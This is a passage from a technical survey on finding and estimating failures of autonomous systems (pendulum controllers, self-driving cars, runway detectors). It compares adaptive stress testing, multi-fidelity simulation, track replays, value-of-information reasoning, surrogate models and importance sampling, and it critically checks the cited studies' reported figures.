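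They tested the method on an inverted pendulum that a neural network keeps upright, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and a lunar lander with noisy sensors. They compared it with particle Gibbs, a sampler that doesn't use gradients, and with direct simulation.

| System | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Particle Gibbs | Direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
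| Car at crosswalk | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% |

*Share of samples that fail.*

Only the last column estimates the failure probability, because direct simulation draws disturbances at their natural rates. The other columns show the share of each sampler's runs that fail. Delecki and colleagues also report that their method found failures 5–10 times faster than the alternatives. That figure is doubtful, because several of the published failures-per-second values don't match the failure rates and running times in the same table.

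The samples include kinds of failure that the other methods missed. In some of the crosswalk failures, the car had already stopped and the pedestrian walked into it, which raises a question about who was to blame more than about the car's policy. The pendulum fell in both directions, but the failures had a mean log-likelihood of −17.4 in one direction and −28.1 in the other, so the controller may resist disturbances better on one side.

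Comparisons of how likely failures are depend strongly on the assumed noise. If two failures of equal length differ by 10.7 in log-likelihood, one is about 44,000 times as likely as the other. If the disturbances were 20% larger than assumed, the gap would shrink to 7.4 and the ratio to about 1,700. In the crosswalk test, the variances of the sensor noise and the pedestrian's acceleration were chosen as plausible values. If real pedestrians accelerate more than assumed, failures involving their movements would make up a larger share of the sample, and failures from sensor noise a smaller one.

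The method also needs a simulator and a system under test that the software can differentiate. That excludes most systems that testers have to treat as black boxes.

### How a small error reorders the failures

Suppose a system can fail in two ways. A blackout needs three sensor dropouts in a row, each with probability p, and a software fault has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The blackout is the more likely failure only if p is above about 0.046. Its probability is 1.25 in 10,000 if p = 0.05, but 0.64 in 10,000 if p = 0.04.

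An engineer who has seen 20 dropouts in 400 trials would estimate p as 0.05. But the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.031 to 0.076, so the probability of a blackout could be from 0.3 to 4.4 in 10,000. The data are only 1.6 times as probable if p is 0.05 as if p is 0.04. The engineer would need about 4,600 trials to tell the two values apart with a 5% risk of error either way.

Adaptive stress testing with p = 0.05 would return the blackout as the likelier of the two failures, without showing that this ranking is uncertain. A Bayesian calculation with a flat prior gives the ranking about a two-in-three chance of being correct. Uncertainty about p does not affect falsification, because both failures are possible at any value of p above zero.

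When only the disturbance probabilities are in doubt, testers can re-rank the failures they found without repeating the simulations. Changing these probabilities doesn't change which sequences of disturbances end in failure, so testers can recalculate the probability of each failing run for every plausible value of p. They should still repeat the search at a few other values of p, because the original search may have skipped runs that seemed too unlikely.

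The estimated probability of the top-ranked failure is also too high, for the same reason that the policy with the best score in a model looks safer than it is. If 100 failures are equally likely and their estimated probabilities are typically off by a factor of two, the highest estimate will be about five or six times too high. An engineer who fixes only that failure will remove much less risk than the model predicts.

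### Starting in a cheap simulator

Recalculating probabilities doesn't help if the simulator is wrong about, say, how quickly the car brakes. A more accurate simulator may fix that, but it is usually much slower, and a search may need tens of thousands of steps. Several methods therefore use a faster, less accurate simulator to decide where to search in an accurate one.

In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) pass information only from a low-fidelity simulator to a high-fidelity one. They first run adaptive stress testing in the low-fidelity simulator, which needs less compute, until it finds a failure. They then use this failure as a demonstration for a second algorithm, which trains in the high-fidelity simulator. Training starts near the end of the demonstration, where only a few more steps are needed to cause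 a failure. Once the algorithm finds a failure from there, it starts a few steps earlier, and it repeats this until it can cause a failure from the beginning. The algorithm may depart from the demonstration, so it can find a similar but not identical failure.

The algorithm also has a rule for rejecting false alarms from the faster simulator. It trains for a limited number of rounds at each starting point, and abandons the candidate if it moves back five times in a row without finding a failure. Many false alarms take little computation to reject because the early runs are short.

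The tests used a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. In each, the cheap simulator left out something different.

| What the cheap simulator lacked | Cheap steps | Accurate steps after the cheap search | Accurate steps without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Precise positions and speeds | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| Filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
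| Realistic laser-based perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The method cut the number of steps run in the accurate simulator to between 4.7% and 44.1% of the usual number. Reusing the policy from the less accurate simulator, instead of training a new one, cut it to about 6% in two tests, but in other attempts the reused policy found no failures.

In the test without filtering, the method used 112,000 steps in the less accurate simulator to save 26,200 steps in the accurate one, so it saves time only if the less accurate simulator is more than about four times as fast. The study reports a single figure for each method and does not show how much the results vary between runs. In a final demonstration with DriveSim, an industrial simulator from NVIDIA, the method found a failure in 4,060 accurate steps, which took ten hours. This demonstration had no comparison run, and the car still followed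 a simple rule for keeping its distance.

The method's main weakness is that some failures in the accurate simulator may have no close counterpart in the faster, less accurate one. Koren and colleagues warn that starting the search from the faster simulator's failures can make such failures harder to find. They accept this bias when the aim is to find one instructive failure, but say it could be a critical flaw when estimating the total failure probability.

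### Moving back and forth between simulators

Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, pass information in both directions. Their "knowledge MDP" adds a component K to the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards. K contains the learner's estimates of the transitions and rewards, and the number of samples behind each estimate. The learner treats a state-action pair as unknown until it has enough samples of that pair. The reward can depend on K, so developers can encourage exploration where samples are few.

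The search begins in the simulator that needs the least computation and moves to a more accurate one after ten known pairs in a row. It moves back after five unknown pairs in a row if the current pair is also unknown in the less accurate simulator and the learner has gained new knowledge in the meantime. The learner therefore tries uncertain actions where mistakes waste less computation. When it plans in the less accurate simulator, it uses estimates from the more accurate one wherever it has them.

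A pair counts as "known" once it has enough samples, but the simulator can still be wrong about it. The experiment also set a loose standard for "known", allowing an error of 0.25 at 50% confidence, which takes only about a dozen samples by Hoeffding's formula.

Some of the failures come from faster, less accurate simulators, so the algorithm ends with a plausibility check. It checks that every transition in each failure can happen in the most accurate simulator, either by looking up the transition probabilities or, if they aren't available, by sampling the step repeatedly. It discards any failure with a transition that fails this check. The check doesn't establish that a failure is likely, and sampling can reject a real one. For example, 300 samples have about a 5% chance of missing a transition with a probability of 1%.

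Beard and Baheri tested the two-way method on a 4×4 grid, in 25 trials with random starting positions. The system under test headed for a goal, while the learner tried to block it or collide with it. In the accurate simulator, a player in a puddle had only a 20% chance of moving to the intended cell. The simpler simulator ignored this effect. Early in the search, the two-way method found up to about six times as many failures per sample as a search in the accurate simulator alone, but this advantage disappeared once the searches had converged.

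The experiment shows only that the switching rule can work in a small grid world. Two players on 16 cells have 256 joint positions, and with five possible moves there are only 1,280 pairs of position and move to learn. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so it may never return to the same state, and counting visits would not work without some way of grouping similar states. The simulators differed only in how they treated puddles. The reward had no term for the probability of a disturbance, so the experiment didn't test whether the method finds likely failures. Beard and Baheri write that the method needs further development before it can compete with existing ones.

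### Predicting when simulators agree

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, apply the same idea to software that drives real research vehicles. They train a classifier to predict whether two simulators, one that needs less compute and one that is more accurate, will give the same verdict on a test. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, the test runs in the simulator that needs less compute. Otherwise, it runs in the more accurate one. They trained the classifier on 592 scenarios that they ran in both simulators. The verdicts matched on 78.5% of the scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

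In emergency-braking, cut-in and lane-change scenarios, SimFusion found an average of 156 failures per search, counting only those that occurred in the accurate simulator. Three other searches had the same time budget as SimFusion within each scenario. A search in the accurate simulator alone found 74 failures on average, and one that used a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of a test, found 96. (Some methods, such as the one in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025), correct the surrogate during testing.) A search in the less accurate simulator alone found only about eight. In the cut-in scenario, its 3,675 tests produced no confirmed failures, so a one-way method would have had nothing useful to start from.

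The results reported by Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the classifier accounts for only part of the improvement they attribute to it. SimFusion's lead over a version that chose simulators at random was only 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other. On those figures, random switching would keep roughly 70% of the gain over the accurate simulator alone. The classifier also needs training data, which took 7.4 hours to collect for one of the systems. Including the collection time raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the surrogate's 99 seconds.

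The tests that pass are less trustworthy. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that had passed in the less accurate simulator, this time using the more accurate one. In the more accurate simulator, 20% of them failed in the emergency-braking scenario and 16% in the lane-change scenario. SimFusion is therefore a good way to collect failures, but its passes shouldn't count as evidence of safety. Even the more accurate simulators may differ from reality, and the study did not repeat any of the failures with a real car.

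### Failures that persist across simulators

If nobody knows which simulator is most accurate, testers can look for failures that occur in several. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, a search that runs every test in two simulators. It prioritises tests in which the car drifts far from the centre of its lane in both simulators and by similar amounts, as well as tests that differ from those it has already found.

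MultiSim searches for failures in two simulators together. It was tested on three lane-keeping systems, with a third simulator used to check the results. A failure counted as valid only if it recurred in all five reruns in the third simulator. About 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% from searches in one simulator and 65% from an earlier method that searches two simulators separately and then combines the results.

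The comparison with searches in one simulator somewhat favors MultiSim. Failures from those searches had to recur in both of the other simulators to count as valid, whereas MultiSim's had already occurred in two and only had to recur in the third. If each simulator independently reproduced 69% of another's failures, 47% of the failures found in one simulator would recur in both of the others, but 69% of the failures already found in two would recur in the third. Filtering out failures that occur in only one simulator could therefore explain nearly all of the difference in validity. The main benefit of running both simulators during the search is probably that the algorithm wastes less effort refining tests that fail in only one.

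Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect of the driving system. That is reasonable if the simulators make different mistakes, but two of the three use the same game engine and similar physics, so they may share some mistakes. Requiring agreement also discards real failures that only one simulator is detailed enough to reproduce. It is a sensible way to screen out false alarms when engineers have time to investigate only a few failures, but it is not evidence that the discarded failures are harmless.

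The same idea can work with a single simulator whose parameters are uncertain. For instance, a tester could draw 20 friction coefficients from the posterior and prefer tests in which the system fails with most of them.

### Replaying simulated failures on a track

Only a physical test can show whether a simulated failure happens in reality. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed simulation of a test track in California and then checked the results on the track itself. In their scenario, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and continues. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

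One study simulated 1,294 versions of a scenario with a car and a pedestrian, of which 2% were unsafe. From these, the researchers chose two unsafe cases, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were clearly safe. They staged all seven with a real car and a pedestrian dummy, repeating each several times.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
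| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, five of the eight runs of simulated failures (62.5%) were unsafe, and one of them ended in a collision with the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were also safe on the track. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the simulation helped to find dangerous cases. The share of simulated failures that recur on the track is much less certain. Even if the eight runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 24% to 91%, and they came from only two cases.

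The results also varied from run to run. In one of the marginal cases, the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian ranged from 3 to 14 metres. In another, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation. Some of this variation arose because an operator had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out. A failure that doesn't recur on the track may therefore be real, but the testers did not reproduce its conditions exactly.

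A simulated failure that recurs in a real-world test may have a different cause there. Fremont and colleagues traced the collision to the car's perception software, which stopped detecting the pedestrian for at least a second. They attributed most of the other unsafe runs to its planning software, which alternated between yielding and overtaking. They based these diagnoses on the track data and didn't establish whether the simulated failures had the same causes.

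Even a low rate of missed failures would matter, because 98% of the simulated cases were safe. If 1.3% of those were unsafe in reality, they would produce as many real violations as all the simulated failures together. Fifteen runs, ten of them in cases chosen for being marginal, can't rule that out. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and some 25 runs took another half day. Because track testing takes this much work, testers can replay only a few of the failures a search finds, and even fewer of the tests that passed.

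## Choosing the next test by what it could change

Track time is scarce and accurate simulators are slow, so testers have to choose their next test carefully. The best choice depends on whether they want to expose a failure for engineers to fix, reduce uncertainty about the model, or improve the decision about whether to deploy the system. A test that serves one of these aims well can be useless for another.

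### Three aims in the three-state example

If testers can start the real vehicle in either normal operation or degraded perception, they should expect to see a failure sooner from degraded perception. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, they need about ten tests on average from there, but about 510 steps from normal operation. Covering the camera completely might be even quicker. The engineers would then have a failure to study, but they would learn almost nothing about b, which describes dirty cameras and low sun in ordinary traffic.

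Estimating b takes many ordinary spells of degraded perception. A thousand steps of normal driving include about 20 such spells. If two end in failure, the exact 95% interval for b runs from about 0.01 to 0.32, and the 50-step failure probability could be anywhere from 1% to 26%, even if a is known to be 0.02. If a thousand tests start in degraded perception and 100 end in failure, the interval for b narrows to about 0.08 to 0.12 and the failure probability to between 7.6% and 10.9%. Collecting a thousand spells by normal driving would take about 51,000 steps.

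However, the tests started in degraded perception give no information about a. An engineer has to observe normal driving to learn how often a backup sensor will take over.

When both values are uncertain, the best next test depends on the data already collected. The vehicle records cover 5,000 steps of normal driving and 100 spells of degraded perception, so the standard error is about 10% of the estimate for a and 30% for b. The failure probability is roughly proportional to the product of a and b, so b accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance in the estimated failure probability. If every test costs the same, the next ones should all start in degraded perception until the records contain about 2,100 spells. At that point, another step of normal driving reduces the uncertainty just as much.

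The decision to deploy may need no further tests. Suppose the developers will release the vehicle if its 50-step failure probability is below 25%. The existing records put that probability between 3.3% and 20% with 95% confidence, so more data would make the estimate more precise but probably wouldn't change the decision. If the limit is 10% instead, it falls within that range, and tests of b become very useful.

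Tests that start in a rare state have to reproduce the conditions in which the state normally arises. In the earlier example with two causes of degraded perception, a dirty camera leads to failure with probability 0.05 and low sun with probability 0.2. Testers who stage only low sun would estimate b at about 0.2, twice its true average. They should test each cause separately and weight the results by how often each cause occurs, which they can learn only from ordinary driving. The vehicle's starting speed and distance from other traffic also have to be realistic.

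Testers must also run these tests on the real vehicle, since a simulator that assumes b = 0.1 cannot measure b.

### The value of information

The value of information measures how much a test is expected to improve a decision. It is the expected payoff of deciding after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff of deciding now. In symbols,

VOI = E_y[max_d E(U | d, y)] − max_d E(U | d),

where y is the test result, d is the decision and U is the payoff.

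Suppose a system is safe with probability 0.8. Deploying it gains 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is not, while holding it back gives 0. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the developers should hold it back. They should deploy only if the probability that it is safe rises above 10/11, or about 0.91.

A simulated test that gives the right verdict 95% of the time, for safe and unsafe systems alike, can raise the probability that the system is safe enough to justify deployment. The system is safe and passes with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and is unsafe and passes with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the developers deploy after a pass and hold back after a fail, their expected payoff is 0.76 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 6.6. Without the test it was 0, so the test is worth 6.6.

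Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the simulator is so wrong about this system that its result is right only half the time. The simulated test is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, and its value falls to 4.08. A physical test that is right 90% of the time is worth 5.2, so it is the better choice if it costs less than 1.12 more than the simulated one.

| Test | Right verdicts | Value before costs |
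|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 100% | 8 |
| Simulator known to be sound | 95% | 6.6 |
| Physical test | 90% | 5.2 |
| Simulator with a 20% chance of a coin-toss verdict | 86% | 4.08 |
| Weak test | 70% | 0 |

The weak test reduces uncertainty, but neither result changes the decision. A pass raises the probability that the system is safe from 0.8 to about 0.903, still below the 0.91 needed to deploy. Two independent weak tests are worth 2.12 together, because two passes justify deployment. Choosing tests by their individual value can therefore miss a useful combination.

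A test's value depends on the payoffs as much as on the probabilities. If deploying an unsafe system lost 1,000 instead of 100, the 95% test would also be worth nothing, because even after a pass the risk would be too high to deploy. People who disagree about how bad an accident would be will therefore disagree about which tests are worth running, even if they agree on all the probabilities.

### Why more runs on the same simulator stop helping

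Running a doubtful simulator more often removes the 5% of wrong verdicts that are due to chance, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulator itself. If the simulator has the friction wrong, say, that error is present in every run. In the example, a single coin toss therefore applies to the whole simulator and biases every run towards the same verdict.

With unlimited runs, a sound simulator always gives the right verdict and a faulty one does so half the time. Overall accuracy is therefore at most 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the test is worth at most 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 5.2. Three runs already bring its value to about 5.04, so nearly all the benefit of repetition comes from the first few.

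If the faulty simulator's verdict were an independent coin flip on every run, its verdicts would be mixed and testers would soon notice. They could then ignore the simulator and hold the system back, so the value could rise to 6.4. Consistent errors are more harmful because testers can't tell a consistently wrong simulator from a sound one.

The same limit applies to any set of results with correlated errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that such a set is equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources. If the results are equally precise and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of n results is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, the average of a million runs is less precise than the average of five independent results.

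Once repetition has brought the simulator's value to 5.2, a physical test with independent errors adds 1.08. Establishing whether the simulator is sound would add slightly more, 1.2, even though it would not test the system itself.

### Mapping the failures with a surrogate

Practical algorithms usually replace the value of information with a score that is easier to calculate. Many fit a surrogate model to the results so far and use its predictions to choose the next run. An early version in Moss (2021), *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, is designed only to expose failures. It learns from past failures which items in a fixed dataset the system will probably get wrong, and tests those next.

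*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a surrogate to estimate the failure probability as well. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby inputs have similar results and gives less certain predictions further from the inputs already tested. For each set of test conditions x, it gives a predicted probability of failure f̂(x) and an uncertainty σ̂(x). The method also needs an operational model p(x), which describes how likely those conditions are in use.

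Each round adds three runs, chosen by different rules:

- Exploration picks the conditions with the highest σ̂(x)p(x)^(1/αt), where t is the number of the round and α is a constant. This favours likely conditions at first, but the exponent shrinks over time, so the search gradually spreads to unlikely ones.
- Boundary refinement replaces σ̂(x) in that formula with f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1σ̂(x). The first term is largest where f̂(x) = 0.5, on the predicted boundary between passing and failing.
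- Failure sampling draws conditions at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to p(x).

After the last round, the method evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 points and adds up the operational probability of the points where the surrogate predicts failure. This takes little computation because it doesn't run the system again.

The main test used a neural network that detects runways in camera images, so that an aircraft can land itself. A flight simulator generated the images for different distances and angles of approach. The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 chosen runs, whereas sampling from the operational model would have found about six misses in the same number of runs. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.58% after just over 400 runs.

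Nobody knows the runway detector's true failure probability, so Moss and colleagues checked the method's accuracy on artificial problems with known answers. One problem has two separate square failure regions, and they used it to test each of the three rules on its own, with 90 runs each and five repetitions.

| Rule | Runs that failed | Error in estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4.4% |
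| Boundary refinement | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Failure sampling | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

The rule that exposed the most failures gave an estimate with about five times the error of exploration, which exposed the fewest. Boundary refinement did badly because it can use all its runs tracing one failure region and miss the other. The combination had the smallest error, but with only five repetitions, the difference from exploration may be due to chance. Its clearer advantage is that it found nearly seven times as many failures as exploration without losing accuracy.

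The method also works when the same conditions sometimes lead to failure and sometimes don't. In a navigation problem with a failure probability of about 0.041%, around 9% of the runs it chose failed. When outcomes vary in this way, the method estimates the failure probability from the observed results instead of the surrogate's predictions over the grid. It weights each result by the probability of the conditions occurring in operation divided by the probability that the method would choose them, so results from conditions it tests more often than they occur in operation count for less.

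### Letting a language model choose the conditions

The runway study varied only two numbers. A camera system can also fail because of the weather, the season or the background, and a tester has to describe these before an algorithm can search them. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses a language model for this search. The model selects one keyword from each of several categories, such as "twilight" and "fog", and other software turns the description into an image for the system under test. A separate Gaussian process for each category records which keywords tend to lead to failure.

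The language model normally chooses the next test by its own reasoning. With probability ε, the algorithm overrides it and selects the description with the highest product of predicted failure and operational probability. In the experiments, ε was 0 or 0.1.

The first experiment used a classifier for handwritten digits in ten colours, which gives 100 combinations. Martin and colleagues left some combinations out of its training data to create known weaknesses. The search did well when they had removed all examples of one digit or one colour, and much worse when they had removed ten random combinations. This is probably partly because the search uses separate surrogates for digit and colour. With ten random combinations missing, the classifier fails about a tenth of the time on each digit and each colour on average, so neither surrogate has much of a pattern to learn. A driving system that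 fails only when snow and low sun occur together would pose the same problem.

In the second experiment, the system under test detects other aircraft so that a drone can avoid them. The test conditions fell into five categories, with 1,440 possible combinations. The search with the informed override found failures faster than a search with a random override, and found many more failures than a search without any override. Giving the language model direct access to the surrogate's uncertainty worked less well than the override, partly because the model sometimes repeated tests.

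The algorithm in *AutoODD* overrides the usual choice with the input that has the highest predicted probability of failure, but a later passage refers to the highest uncertainty instead. The choice between them affects what the search can miss. Martin and colleagues claim that any ε above zero guarantees coverage of all the inputs, but they also warn that the override can miss failures unlike those already found. The warning is more convincing, because always testing the most probable failure can leave out conditions that are wrongly predicted to pass. The test images were also partly generated by AI, so some failures may reflect unrealistic images rather than weaknesses that would matter in flight.

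### Steering tests towards uncertain transitions

A surrogate of this kind treats a whole run as one input with one result. When the model is an MDP, testers can instead direct each run towards the transition probabilities they know least about. *Uncertainty-aware Exploration in Model-based Testing* (Camilli, Gargantini and colleagues) assumes that the tester knows the states, the actions and which probabilities are uncertain. Each uncertain probability has a prior, which the method updates after every observed transition.

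For each group of uncertain probabilities, the method first calculates which actions are most likely to lead the system there. At every step of a test, it then chooses at random among those actions, with weights that depend on the strategy:

- The flat strategy, used as the baseline, gives them equal weight.
- The history strategy gives less weight to groups that the tests have already visited often.
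- The distance strategy gives more weight to groups whose 95% posterior intervals are wide.
- The frequency strategy gives more weight to groups that the system uses often in operation.

Camilli and colleagues compared the strategies on models of a home security system, a remote healthcare service and an online shop, with 2,000 tests per trial and 100 trials. The flat strategy's estimates were off by more than 50% on average. The distance strategy's were off by an average of 9% to 23%, depending on the system. The researchers also changed some true probabilities by 0.02 to 0.08 and counted how often the updated interval excluded the original value. The distance strategy detected 73%, 56% and 84% of the changes in the three systems, compared with 28%, 39% and 57% for the flat strategy.

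In nine larger artificial models, a mixture of the distance and frequency strategies gave the best result, a posterior interval 2.65 times narrower than the flat strategy's. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this is like having about seven times as many relevant observations. The gain was largest when only 20% of the transitions were uncertain. With 80% uncertain, the distance strategy's intervals were only about 1.25 times narrower, because almost any test then visits an uncertain transition.

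A wide interval doesn't always matter for safety. The distance strategy would use tests on a faraway car's choice between two harmless lanes if the probability of each choice were very uncertain. The frequency strategy can neglect the transitions that lead to failure, because they may seldom occur in operation.

### Collecting data where the verdict depends on it

A method has to calculate how each uncertain probability affects the safety requirement to avoid testing harmless transitions. Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction*, do this with a tool called VERACITY. VERACITY needs a Markov chain with unknown probabilities, separately testable components, and requirements with numerical limits, such as a failure probability below 0.04.

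In each round, VERACITY calculates a confidence interval for every property that has a requirement. If all the intervals are on the right side of their limits, or any interval is entirely on the wrong side, it stops. Otherwise, it gives each unresolved requirement the weight

(width of the interval) / (distance from its midpoint to the limit).

VERACITY multiplies each requirement's weight by the property's sensitivity to each component's probabilities, measured as the absolute value of the derivative. The sum of these products over the requirements is the component's share of the round's budget, and dividing that share by the cost of one test gives the number of tests. VERACITY concentrates on requirements that look close to being violated, because a single violation is enough to decide the verdict.

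In the main example, a remote healthcare service relies on three outside services for medical analysis, pharmacy orders and alarms. Each alarm test uses 2 units of the testing budget, and each test of the other two services uses 1. VERACITY confirmed all three requirements with 95% confidence using 55,000 units, while dividing each round's budget equally took 125,000.

Alasmari and colleagues then tried 33 random versions of this service and 30 of an online shop, at three confidence levels. VERACITY needed less testing in about 70% to 85% of the comparisons. It can need more when an equal division is nearly the best one or when early results are misleading. No method can always need the least testing. For example, if a system needs two services and one of them never works, testing only that service would reveal the fault soonest, but nobody knows beforehand which one it is.

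VERACITY's formula also doesn't account for how much data each component already has. In the three-state example, the 50-step failure probability is about five times as sensitive to a small change in a as to the same change in b. With equal costs, the formula would put about 83% of the next test budget into normal driving, even though the records already contain 5,000 steps of it. With that split, 1,000 more tests would reduce the standard error of the estimated failure probability from about 2.8 percentage points to 1.8. Starting all 1,000 tests in degraded perception would reduce it to 1.2. Multiplying the sensitivity to each parameter by that parameter's current uncertainty would correct this.

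Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, come closer to the decision itself. They first calculate which parameter values satisfy the requirement. The posterior probability of those values is the confidence C that the system satisfies it. For each possible action, they predict the new confidence C′ and choose the actions with the largest gain,

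|0.5 − C′| − |0.5 − C|.

This method favours data expected to move the confidence towards 0 or 1. In simulated trials on a small model, it gave more accurate verdicts than choosing actions at random, except when the true parameter was close to the boundary between satisfying and violating the requirement, where even a small error in the estimate can reverse the verdict. How much a wrong verdict there matters depends on how much worse a system that just violates the requirement is than one that just satisfies it.

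The gain formula differs from the value of information in two ways. First, it scores a move towards certainty the same however much harm a wrong decision would do. Second, Polgreen and colleagues predict C′ from the average expected data, whereas the value of a test often comes from an unlikely result. A test that will probably confirm what everyone believes may still be worth running if an unexpected result would stop an unsafe deployment.

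### When the surrogate or the prior is wrong

All these methods choose tests using the same estimates that the tests are meant to correct. If a surrogate wrongly predicts that some conditions are safe, the algorithm may not test them, and the mistake can go uncorrected. The resulting error can be large. Boundary refinement, for example, had an error of 93.7% on a problem with only two failure regions.

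A simple safeguard is to reserve some runs for conditions drawn at random from the operational model and compare their results with the surrogate's predictions. By the rule for clean samples, 300 runs without a wrong prediction show with 95% confidence that the surrogate is wrong in at most about 1% of operation. That bound is too high for the runway detector, whose estimated failure probability is only 0.58%. Showing that the surrogate's error rate is at most a tenth of that figure would take about 5,200 such runs, five times as many as the method used to produce the estimate. That is still far fewer than the roughly 66,000 random runs needed to estimate the failure probability directly to within 10%.

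Random runs in the same simulator can't reveal errors in the simulator or the operational model. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends heavily on the operational model and suggest learning it from flight data. They assumed that approach angles vary around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true standard deviation were 0.6, a failure at 4.5 degrees would be about 3.3 times as likely as they assumed. Correcting the weights takes no new runs, but the surrogate may be inaccurate at angles that the algorithm didn't explore because they were too unlikely under the original assumption. To check the simulator, Moss and colleagues propose flying a selection of the safe test conditions and comparing the results with the simulator's.

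An overconfident prior can direct tests away from the probability that most needs testing. Suppose a modeller treats b = 0.1 as if it came from 1,000 observations, when the true value is 0.2. The interval for b is then only about 0.04 wide, so the distance strategy gives it little weight. Even if 100 tests reach degraded perception and 20 fail, the estimate rises only to 0.109. The problem is worse for a probability that the modeller has marked as certain, because the strategies of Camilli and colleagues never target it and the method never updates it.

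The value of information is just as vulnerable. In the deployment example, developers who believe that the system is safe with probability 0.99 would value the 95% test at only 0.455, so if it costs 1, they would skip it and deploy the system. But if the right probability is 0.8, skipping the test lowers their expected payoff by 17.6, from 5.6 to −12. Running the test when 0.99 is right lowers it by only about 0.55. Before skipping a test, the developers should therefore recalculate its value with the most pessimistic prior that they cannot rule out.

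## How much confidence simulated and physical tests give together

Suppose a million independent simulated runs include 1,000 failures. The estimated failure probability is 1 in 1,000, with a standard error of √(0.001 × 0.999 / 1,000,000), or about 3 in 100,000. The real system's failure probability could still be 2 in 1,000, more than 30 standard errors away, because the standard error measures only sampling error, the chance variation that comes from running a finite number of tests. It doesn't include model error, the difference between the failure probability in the simulator and in reality. Running more simulations doesn't reduce model error.

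The expected squared error of the estimate is the square of the standard error plus the square of the model error. If the model error is 0.001, the first 1,000 simulated runs reduce the standard error to 0.001 too, for a total error of 0.0014. The other 999,000 runs reduce the total only to 0.0010. About 2,000 physical runs would be as accurate as all million simulated runs. Testers can't calculate that number from the simulated runs alone, because it depends on the model error, which only physical tests can measure.

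### Making rare failures common in simulation

Sampling error is still a problem when failures are very rare. In the earlier example of three sensor dropouts in a row, a dropout probability of 0.05 gives a failure probability of 1.25 in 10,000. Direct simulation needs about 800,000 sequences of three readings to reduce the standard error to 10% of the estimate.

Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulator so that failures become common, then weights each run to correct for the change. The weight is w = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the run's probability under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the changed one. If testers raise the dropout probability to 0.5, one sequence in eight fails. Each failing sequence has weight (0.05/0.5)³ = 0.001, so the estimated failure probability is 1/8 × 0.001, which is again 1.25 in 10,000. Reaching the same precision this way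 takes only about 700 sequences.

The numerator of every weight comes from the model. If the true dropout probability is 0.08, the failing sequences should have weight 0.0041, and the true failure probability is 5.12 in 10,000. Importance sampling instead quickly gives a wrong estimate of 1.25 in 10,000, with a small standard error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to earlier work on self-driving cars in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They argue that importance sampling relies on a distribution of real environments that is hard to model, and that modeling mistakes can bias the resulting guarantee.

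The choice of q can also bias the estimate in practice. If q makes one kind of failure rarer than in the original model, most test campaigns will contain no examples of that kind. The estimate will then usually be too low, and its standard error will not reflect the missing failures.

### Reusing the same runs for other models

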